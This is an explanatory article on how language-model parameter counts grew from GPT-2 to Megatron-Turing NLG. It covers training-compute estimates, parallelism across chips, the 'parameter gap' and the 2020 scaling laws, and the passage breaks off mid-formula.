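# Parameter-count extrapolations of language models and their break after compute-optimal scaling

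## What a parameter count measures

A language model's parameter count is the number of numerical values it learns in training. For several years it was the usual measure of a model's size. Between 2019 and 2021 the largest counts grew about tenfold a year, and many people extrapolated from this growth and expected models of 100 trillion parameters by about 2023. The trend broke in 2022, when researchers found that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size. By late 2026 total counts were rising again, though in models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time.

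### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) describes parameters as the internal variables that a model adjusts during training. Most of them are weights. A single layer that links each of 1,000 units to each of 4,000 others has 4 million weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them.

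A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The ratio varies slightly with the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 0.7 words per token. Its models used a fixed list of 50,257 different tokens.

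During training, a language model receives text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, went through roughly 100,000 of these adjustments, most of them on batches of 3.2 million tokens.

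A model with low loss is not necessarily useful. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) relied on loss in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, because it correlates well with results on many other language tasks. The correlation was good enough to guide very large investments, but the formulas behind those investments predict only loss.

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. Running the model to answer users is called inference. The model takes in the user's text, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token requires a pass through the network, so a larger dense model needs more computation for every token it produces.

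### Training compute

Researchers count the cost of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, from text to prediction, the parameter multiplies an incoming number and the network adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass works out how the prediction error, or loss, depends on each parameter. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, splits this pass into two calculations for each layer. They find how the loss would change with the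 layer's weights and with its inputs, and the second result is needed to correct the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 and the total is 6. Inference needs only the forward pass, at about 2 × N operations per token.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need ten years to complete the training.

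The formula omits the operations a model uses to compare the tokens of a passage with one another, a step called attention. Their share of the total grows with the length of the passage. Brown and colleagues put that share at typically under 10% for the models they compared. A more detailed formula from Kaplan and colleagues puts it between 1% and 2% for GPT-3, which handled passages of 2,048 tokens. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. GPT-3 trained on its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times, but on less than half of its filtered web text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still calls the formula the standard approximation for dense models.

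The formula multiplies N by D, so a fixed compute budget determines only their product. The compute used for GPT-3 could have trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one with 1.75 trillion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues noted that one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier Facebook model with less than a seventh of the parameters. Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model from Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took somewhat more compute. *UberWeb* (2026) lists it at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

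| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | about 5,600 | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | about 113 | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 175B | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | about 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

The formula gives the compute required for each combination of model size and training text, but it cannot show which combination gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. That has to be found by experiment, and the experiments of 2020 favoured larger models, while those of 2022 showed a need for much more text. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, estimated that a trillion-parameter model would cost about $25 million to train on the earlier pattern and about $650 million on the later one. The more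 expensive model would also be much more capable, although the two would have the same parameter count.

### Total and active parameters

So far N has been a single number, but a mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, has two parameter counts. A dense network sends every token through the same large block of weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts network has several such blocks side by side, called experts, and a small component called a router. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token through the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The router chooses experts for each token in every such layer, which is finer routing than Lohn describes when he calls these systems smaller specialised models stitched together, with each query going to the most suitable one.

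Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus eight experts of 10 billion parameters each, counted across all layers. The router picks two experts per token. The model's total count is 10 + 8 × 10 = 90 billion parameters, but each token uses only 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 billion, the active count. Training compute scales with the active count, so training on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what a dense model with 90 billion parameters would need. If the model had eight more experts and the router still picked two, the total count would rise to 170 billion, while the active count and training compute would barely change.

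*Parameter count* is therefore ambiguous for a sparse model. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI previewed in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It is nearly six times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters but less than a third of its size by active parameters.

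### Why size became the headline figure

Developers and commentators mostly compared models by size rather than by training compute or the amount of training text, largely because size was convenient. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón gathered the parameter counts of 139 machine learning systems in 2021 for Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. They gave three reasons for tracking size: earlier work had tied it to performance, it served as a proxy (an easily observed stand-in) for a model's complexity, and it was usually given in the paper or easy to work out.

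A model's parameter count was easy to work out from its dimensions, as GPT-3 shows. Brown and colleagues gave it 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is how many numbers each layer passes on for every token. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a layer in a network of this design has about 12 times the square of the width in parameters, which gives 173.9 billion for the 96 layers. The tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers bring the total to 174.6 billion, by adding another 0.6 billion, and OpenAI rounded this up to 175 billion. Compute was harder to compare because it also required the number of tokens, or else the hardware and the hours.

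The compilers acknowledged that training compute and dataset size were arguably better indicators, and that counts were hardly comparable across architectures, since a mixture-of-experts model can have more parameters but use far less compute per parameter. They also tended to include papers that stated the count plainly, particularly those on models built to test how large a model could get, so a trend fitted to their sample is skewed towards the largest models.

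Size did directly determine one practical matter, the memory a model needed. A computer has to store every parameter, usually in 16 bits (2 bytes), so 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes (GB). Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *SmoothQuant* that just running the model therefore takes five of Nvidia's A100 chips, which hold 80 GB each. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the memory needed. Our World in Data gives 700 GB for the same model, which corresponds to 4 bytes per parameter, so a memory estimate means little unless it states how many bytes each parameter takes. The more recent GLM-5.1, with 754 billion parameters, takes up about 1.5 terabytes in 16 bits, according to *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026).

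In sparse models, the total parameter count determines how much memory is needed, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts. The hypothetical model above would use as much compute per token as a dense model with 30 billion parameters, but it would still need 180 GB to hold all 90 billion of its parameters at 2 bytes each.

### Reading growth on a logarithmic scale

Charts of model size almost always use a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by ten, or one order of magnitude. On a linear axis that included GPT-3, models from before 2018 would be too small to distinguish from zero. On a logarithmic axis, growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so a model size that grows tenfold a year doubles about every 3.6 months.

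Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found that the parameter counts of language models grew by seven orders of magnitude from 1950 to 2018 and by another five from 2018 to 2022. That is a doubling roughly every three years in the first period and roughly every three months in the second.

Growth rates are hard to estimate precisely over a short period. In the 2021 compilation, Epoch AI puts the doubling time of language models' parameter counts after the bend at 4 to 8 months in one place and at 3 to 5 months, estimated by eye, in another. These lines lie close together on the chart but diverge quickly when extended. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, two years of doubling every 8 months gives 1.4 trillion, while doubling every 3 months gives about 45 trillion.

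If parameter counts grew tenfold a year from GPT-3 in mid-2020, they would pass 100 trillion in early 2023. On the chart, this takes less than three more steps of the same height as the earlier ones. At 2 bytes per parameter, a dense model of that size would take up 200 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 2,500 chips with 80 GB each. Training it on the same amount of text as GPT-3 would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 570 times GPT-3's compute, and would provide one token for every 333 parameters.

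## How model sizes grew from GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion. Software that spread one model over hundreds of chips made most of this growth possible. There was one very large step to GPT-3 in May 2020, and the steps afterwards were much smaller.

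### Published sizes, 2019 to 2022

The table below lists nine of the best-known models of the period. Their developers published all the sizes, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. For GPT-2, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) gives 40 gigabytes of training text but no token count. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reports 300,000 training steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and the table's token count for that model is the product of these three numbers. The T5 figures come from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and the size of Turing-NLG comes from Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020). *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher and also listed the size of Jurassic-1. The PaLM figures come from *Transformer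 models* (2023), a catalogue of language models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | – | – |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | about 157 billion | about 19 |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | over 1 trillion | about 90 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | – | – |
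| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion | – | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |

From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, parameter counts grew from 175 billion to 530 billion, while training tokens stayed close to 300 billion. Developers were putting their extra compute into larger models, as "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended in early 2020.

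Training compute did not grow in proportion to parameter count. GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters as T5-11B but took only about ten times the compute, because it trained on less than a third as many tokens. T5 uses only half of its parameters for each token, which partly offset that difference. PaLM was 2% larger than Megatron-Turing NLG but took about three times the compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²³).

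Larger models kept scoring better, which gave developers reason to keep increasing model size. These papers repeatedly use LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading all of it. Megatron-LM got 66.5% right, and Turing-NLG, with twice the parameters, got 68.0%. Some researchers took that small gain as a sign that adding more orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues disagreed, citing GPT-3's score of 76.2% without any worked examples.

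The next tripling in size raised the score on this test much less. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports 76.6%. Gopher scored 74.5%, below the smaller GPT-3. Scores on other tests changed more. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 78.2%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-3. The models were also trained on different text, so size alone cannot explain the differences in their scores.

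### Why a large model does not fit on one chip

Training takes far more memory than storing a finished model. The backward pass computes one number per parameter, its gradient, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, also stores two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each in 16-bit form, and the optimizer stores the two averages and a more precise copy of the parameter at 4 bytes each. GPT-2 therefore takes up 3 GB in storage but 24 GB in training.

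Training also has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass has used them. For GPT-2, working on 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens at once, activations took another 60 GB. Keeping only some of them and recalculating the rest reduced this to about 8 GB but required about a third more computation. The chips had 32 GB of memory, and standard software ran out of it when training models above 1.4 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2.

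Speed was the other obstacle. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 on a single Nvidia V100, the standard chip of 2019, would take 288 years.

### Dividing a model across chips

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs.

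Ordinary data parallelism also wastes memory, since 64 chips store 64 identical sets of optimizer averages. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) removes the duplication in stages. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips needs 120 GB on every chip under ordinary data parallelism. This falls to 31 GB if each chip keeps the optimizer's numbers for only its own 64th of the parameters, to 17 GB if the gradients are also divided, and to under 2 GB if the parameters are divided too. In this last stage, the chips must send one another parameters as each layer needs them, which raises the traffic between them by half.

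With every stage of ZeRO in use, a trillion-parameter model would need 16 GB on each of 1,024 chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that the model would fit but could take more than a year to train on the hardware of the day. They first built the stages that divide the optimizer states and gradients, which were enough to train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting any layer. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG with ZeRO and Nvidia's Megatron software.

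Megatron takes a different route, tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips. Much of a layer consists of two large matrices of weights, A and B, with a simple function f between them. For incoming numbers X, the layer computes f(XA)B. Shoeybi and colleagues cut A into a left and a right half and B into a top and a bottom half, so that

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

One chip calculates the first term and another chip the second, and they exchange results only once, to add them. Cutting A the other way would require an extra exchange before f, because f of a sum is not the sum of the values of f. The attention step is easier to divide because it already consists of independent parts, called heads, and each chip can take some of them. The chips combine results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

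Shoeybi and colleagues split their 8.3-billion-parameter model across 8 chips and ran 64 copies in parallel, using 512 chips in total. Each chip worked at 76% of the speed of a single chip training a small model. At the pace they report, the run took about nine days.

These exchanges require very fast links, which exist only inside a server, the box that holds 8 or 16 chips. In Nvidia's cluster, the links inside a server carried 300 GB a second, and those between servers carried 100 GB. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed. Narayanan and colleagues found that even with the larger A100 chips of 2020, tensor parallelism within one 8-chip server worked only for models of up to about 20 billion parameters.

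Pipeline parallelism suits the slower links. It leaves the layers whole and divides the stack, so that one group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group the following few, and so on. Only the activations at each boundary have to travel. The drawback is idle time, because the last group can do nothing until the first batch of text has passed through all the others. *GPipe* (2018) introduced a remedy, which is to cut each batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another, as on an assembly line. With p stages and m micro-batches, the share of time in which the chips are working is

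m / (m + p − 1)

In a pipeline of 35 stages, an undivided batch (m = 1) would keep each stage busy only 1/35 of the time. Splitting the batch into 140 micro-batches raises that share to about 80%, and 280 micro-batches raise it to about 90%. Chips still sit idle at the end of each batch because all stages must finish before the optimizer updates the parameters. Narayanan and colleagues shortened this pause by giving each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model. This increased training speed by more than 10% in some cases but required more communication between chips.

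OpenAI split GPT-3 both within and between layers to run it on V100 chips. According to Brown and colleagues, OpenAI chose the model's exact width and depth partly so that the work would divide evenly among the chips.

### How Megatron-Turing NLG combined the methods

Megatron-Turing NLG was trained with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, each used where it suited the hardware. The model has 105 layers, each 20,480 numbers wide. Microsoft's 2021 announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describes the arrangement. Tensor parallelism split every layer across the 8 A100 chips of one server, and pipeline parallelism split the stack of layers across 35 servers, with three layers on each. One copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 chips. Data parallelism then added more copies. The tensor parallelism came from Megatron, and the other two methods came from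 DeepSpeed, the Microsoft software library that also includes ZeRO.

Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes per parameter instead of 16 because they include a more precise copy of the gradients. The model then needs 10.6 terabytes, or about 38 GB on each of the 280 A100 chips, roughly half of each chip's memory. Activations for a full batch of 1,920 passages would have added 16.9 terabytes, but processing the passages one at a time reduced this to 8.8 GB.

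The team timed the system at three scales. Eight copies, on 2,240 chips, completed a training step in 60.1 seconds, and twelve copies, on 3,360 chips, took 44.4 seconds. The 50% increase in chips cut the time by only about a quarter, partly because each pipeline was idle for a larger share of the step. The batch could not grow without harming the model, so adding copies left fewer passages for each. If every micro-batch is a single passage, each pipeline has 240 of them with eight copies and 160 with twelve, and its idle time rises from about 12% to 18%. At these speeds, training on 270 billion tokens would take between five and seven weeks.

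DeepMind faced the same problem on Google's TPU chips. Gopher's parameters and optimizer averages took up 2.5 tebibytes, while each processor core had 16 gibibytes of memory. Rae and colleagues divided the optimizer averages among chips, as in ZeRO, and also split the model across chips, using a pipeline only between groups of 1,024. They saved memory by storing the parameters only in 16 bits, which brought the total to about 10 bytes per parameter, but later found that this reduced the model's quality somewhat.

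Software in 2021 could already handle models larger than 530 billion parameters. Six months before the Megatron-Turing NLG announcement, Narayanan and colleagues ran a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 A100 chips, at 52% of their peak speed. They were testing speed and did not fully train the model, but they estimated that doing so would take about three months. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) still builds on the same approach for trillion-parameter models. The projected 100 trillion parameters would have been harder to reach. Villalobos and colleagues compared the 3,072 chips of that test with the 27,648 of Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer. They concluded that a dense model beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably require larger machines, several machines linked together, or slower kinds of memory.

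### Growth rates

The yearly growth factor between two models is their size ratio raised to the power 1/t, where t is the number of years between them. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters, about 353 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and came 2.7 years later. Sizes therefore grew about ninefold a year, which is the source of the common statement that the largest models grew tenfold a year. Shorter intervals give very different rates.

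| Interval | Size ratio | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Turing-NLG | 11 | 1.0 | about 11-fold |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 117 | 1.3 | about 40-fold |
| GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG | 3.0 | 1.4 | about 2.2-fold |
| GPT-3 to PaLM | 3.1 | 1.9 | about 1.8-fold |
| GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG | 353 | 2.7 | about 9-fold |

The ninefold annual average combines a year of rapid growth, a tenfold jump from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 within four months, and a marked slowdown to 2.2-fold a year after May 2020. Starting from 530 billion parameters in October 2021, model size would reach 100 trillion in early 2024 at the ninefold rate and in 2028 at the 2.2-fold rate.

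The slowdown was visible before 2022. The Megatron-Turing NLG announcement included a chart of model sizes with a trend line, which readers of an online forum debated in October 2021. One saw a noticeable slowdown. Another advised against reading much into it, because GPT-3 had been far above the line, earlier models fitted it well, and the pandemic had probably delayed work since. A reply argued that a line through only the models before GPT-3 would be steeper than the one on the chart, which would put the new model further below the trend than any earlier one.

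The readers also disagreed about causes. One blamed computing prices, saying they now took 10 to 16 years to fall tenfold, up from four. Someone objected that prices had begun to fall more slowly six to eight years earlier, so their effect should have been gradual. Others thought the chart was missing models with a trillion parameters. They cited a sparse model from Google and a Microsoft demonstration, which another reader pointed out had run for only a few steps.

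A rough calculation supports the view that growth slowed. If sizes had continued to grow 11-fold a year after Turing-NLG, the largest model would have had about 35 billion parameters in May 2020 and about 1 trillion in October 2021. GPT-3 was five times as large as this trend predicted, and Megatron-Turing NLG was about half as large. That shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown because the trend rests on a handful of models. By April 2022, however, the trend predicted about 3 trillion parameters, and PaLM had less than a fifth of that.

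### The parameter gap

In July 2022, Villalobos and colleagues published a study of these trends, using the sizes of notable machine learning systems (237 according to their summary, 238 according to the full paper). They included a system if it had more than 1,000 citations, clear historical importance, a record result on a relevant test, or an important practical use. The collection covers vision, games and other fields as well as language.

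Model sizes began to grow much faster around 2018. A single line fitted to sizes from then until 2022 gives a growth rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or about eightfold, close to the ninefold figure above. But the line fits poorly, with the date accounting for only 31% of the variation in the logarithm of size (R² = 0.31).

From 2020 on, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number had more than 70 billion, but hardly any were in between. Villalobos and colleagues call this the parameter gap. They fitted a separate line on each side of it, which they consider a better description of the data.

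| Systems, 2018 to 2022 | Number | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 129 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Below the gap | 102 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Above the gap | 27 | about 0 | 0.00 |

Models below the gap grew about threefold a year, while those above it showed no trend. Much of the 0.9 slope therefore reflects the arrival of a new group of very large models, which looks like steady growth when a single line is fitted to all the models. The flat trend above the gap applies to the typical large model, whereas the record size tripled between GPT-3 and PaLM. Many developers built models of almost exactly GPT-3's size, such as Jurassic-1 and Meta's OPT-175B, which kept the average down. A few very large sparse models from the start of the period also distort the line.

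The gap is probably not due to chance. The researchers simulated 10,000 histories in which sizes grew steadily with random scatter, and estimated the probability of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone, the probability was 2%, which is weaker evidence, and only 12 of these models were above the gap. The researchers also warned that splitting so few systems by both date and size risks finding patterns in noise. Some models did fall within the gap, including a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, but these did not meet the criteria or were smaller versions of larger models.

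One explanation the researchers favoured is an engineering threshold at about 20 billion parameters. Up to that size, a model fits into a single server for training. Beyond it, a developer has to rewrite the software to split the model between servers, which takes about as much effort for 40 billion parameters as for 200 billion, so a team that has done this work gets more from it by training a much larger model. The threshold certainly exists, but the practitioners whom the researchers contacted did not describe it as a major factor in their decisions. A similar threshold applies to inference, since one chip could hold a model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion.

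The other explanation is competition with GPT-3. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier dense model, so anyone who wanted to set a new record in text generation had to build a model at least as large or find a better method. Developers with other goals did not need to come near that size. Most of the models above the gap did set records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it were more often built for other tasks or to test new techniques. Villalobos and colleagues considered this explanation the better supported of the two, but doubted that it fully accounted for the gap.

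Their main objection to this explanation was that earlier jumps in model size should have left gaps too. Word2vec, a system from the early 2010s that represented words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times larger than previous language models, but no gap followed. They suggested that 2020 was different because the jump to GPT-3 greatly increased training costs and because researchers now had scaling laws, formulas that predicted how much a larger model would improve.

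## The 2020 scaling law that put extra compute into size

OpenAI published the best known of these scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues trained many small and medium-sized models, fitted formulas to their losses, and concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into parameters rather than text.

### The experiments

The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. These parameter counts exclude the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, which is nearly six passes through the full collection.

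Two models with the same parameter count and the same training would reach nearly the same loss, even if their shapes differed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. The parameter count was therefore a good summary of a model's design.

Kaplan and colleagues then varied one quantity at a time. To isolate size, they trained models of many sizes on all the text until they had almost stopped improving. To isolate text, they trained one large design on smaller and smaller portions of the collection, and stopped each run when its loss on unseen text no longer fell. For compute, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget. In each case the loss followed a power law, a formula in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always divides the loss by the same amount:

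L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the third formula, C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula assumes that the other quantities do not limit the model's performance.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Fall in loss when doubled | Fall in loss when multiplied by ten | Increase needed to halve the loss |
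|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000-fold |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000-fold |

The returns were small but very regular. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the losses lay close to straight lines, with no sign of levelling off at the upper end. Some of these lines spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it.

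### Dividing a compute budget

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the best way to split a compute budget, C, between parameters and training tokens. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) on about 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27). With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times larger but trained on only 6.5 times as much text. Tokens per parameter would fall by a factor of 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute.

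The extra text would hardly lengthen training, because most of it would go into larger batches, which many chips can process at once. The number of training steps would rise by only about 7% for each tenfold increase in compute. This suited developers who were learning to spread one model over hundreds of chips.

The rule seems to conflict with the table above, in which text has a larger exponent than size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes this and explains that a larger model learns more from the same text, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The exponent for text also comes from models trained repeatedly on a limited collection, so it measures the value of having more varied text, while the allocation rule assumes plentiful text and determines how long to keep training.

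### Stopping before convergence

A model has converged when further training barely lowers its loss. Kaplan and colleagues advised stopping well before that point, and their formula for the course of a training run explains why:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the converged loss, which the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is how much further more steps could lower the loss. If a developer makes the model 1% larger without raising the budget, which leaves about 1% fewer steps, the first term falls by 0.077% and the second rises by 0.76%. These changes cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so it is best to stop training when the loss is about 10% above the converged loss.

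"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Researchers typically trained a model until its loss was within about 2% of its value at convergence. The paper estimated that a developer could reach the same loss with 65% less compute by using a model 2.7 times larger and stopping after about an eighth as many steps.

A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the compute-optimal size needed at most 20% more training compute to reach the same loss. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" mentioned that a smaller model could be worthwhile because it would take less compute to run, but the rule counted only training compute.

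### A nearly constant 300 billion tokens

OpenAI followed this advice when it trained GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote that the scaling analysis led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. They credited Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling study, with predicting that a giant model would keep improving and with guiding decisions about model and data size.

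The result supported the compute law. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and losses stayed close to the predicted line for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments. But this did not test the allocation rule, because all eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were trained on 300 billion tokens. Comparing them could not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. DeepMind also trained all six Gopher models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

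Other developers chose similar amounts of training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the same 300 billion tokens for Jurassic-1 and slightly fewer for Megatron-Turing NLG. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, was an exception, trained on 168 billion tokens.

Developers still had unused text. Rae and colleagues collected about 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher and used an eighth of them. For Megatron-Turing NLG, Smith and colleagues discarded about 80% of the web text they had extracted and still had slightly more than the amount they wanted. Their full dataset contained 339 billion tokens, more than the model trained on.

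Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the race to larger models to the 2020 paper, and the common budget of about 300 billion tokens to that paper and GPT-3's training setup. Several of them had also worked on Gopher, so they knew first-hand about at least one of these decisions. But the law cannot explain all of the growth, because GPT-2, Megatron-LM and T5-11B came out before it. It also doesn't explain why the amount of text stayed the same. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, which under the law would have meant about 30% more text, but it was trained on 10% less. A better explanation is that developers copied a setup that had worked.

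Developers did not use the rule's recommended model sizes either. For GPT-3's compute, the paper's fitted constants give a model of roughly 310 to 520 billion parameters, depending on how much compute is lost to large batches. For Megatron-Turing NLG's compute, they give 650 billion to 1.1 trillion. Both models were smaller and were trained on more text per parameter than the rule recommended.

### Parameter count as a stand-in for compute

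Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it rises in proportion to N when D is fixed. The table compares four models with GPT-3.

| Model | Training tokens | Size relative to GPT-3 | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 168 billion | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Jurassic-1 | 300 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gopher | 300 billion | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 270 billion | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Apart from LaMDA, a chart of these models' sizes would look almost the same as a chart of their compute. Compute predicted loss, so a reader could make a good guess at a model's compute and loss from its parameter count alone. Smith and colleagues opened their paper with a chart of model sizes and wrote of sustaining the "seemingly exponential growth" in parameters.

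The proxy worked only for dense models trained on similar amounts of text, so it failed for T5-11B, RoBERTa-Large and PaLM, which were all trained on much more.

Keeping the text constant also limited what larger models could gain, even by the 2020 formulas. Kaplan and colleagues combined size and text in one equation:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

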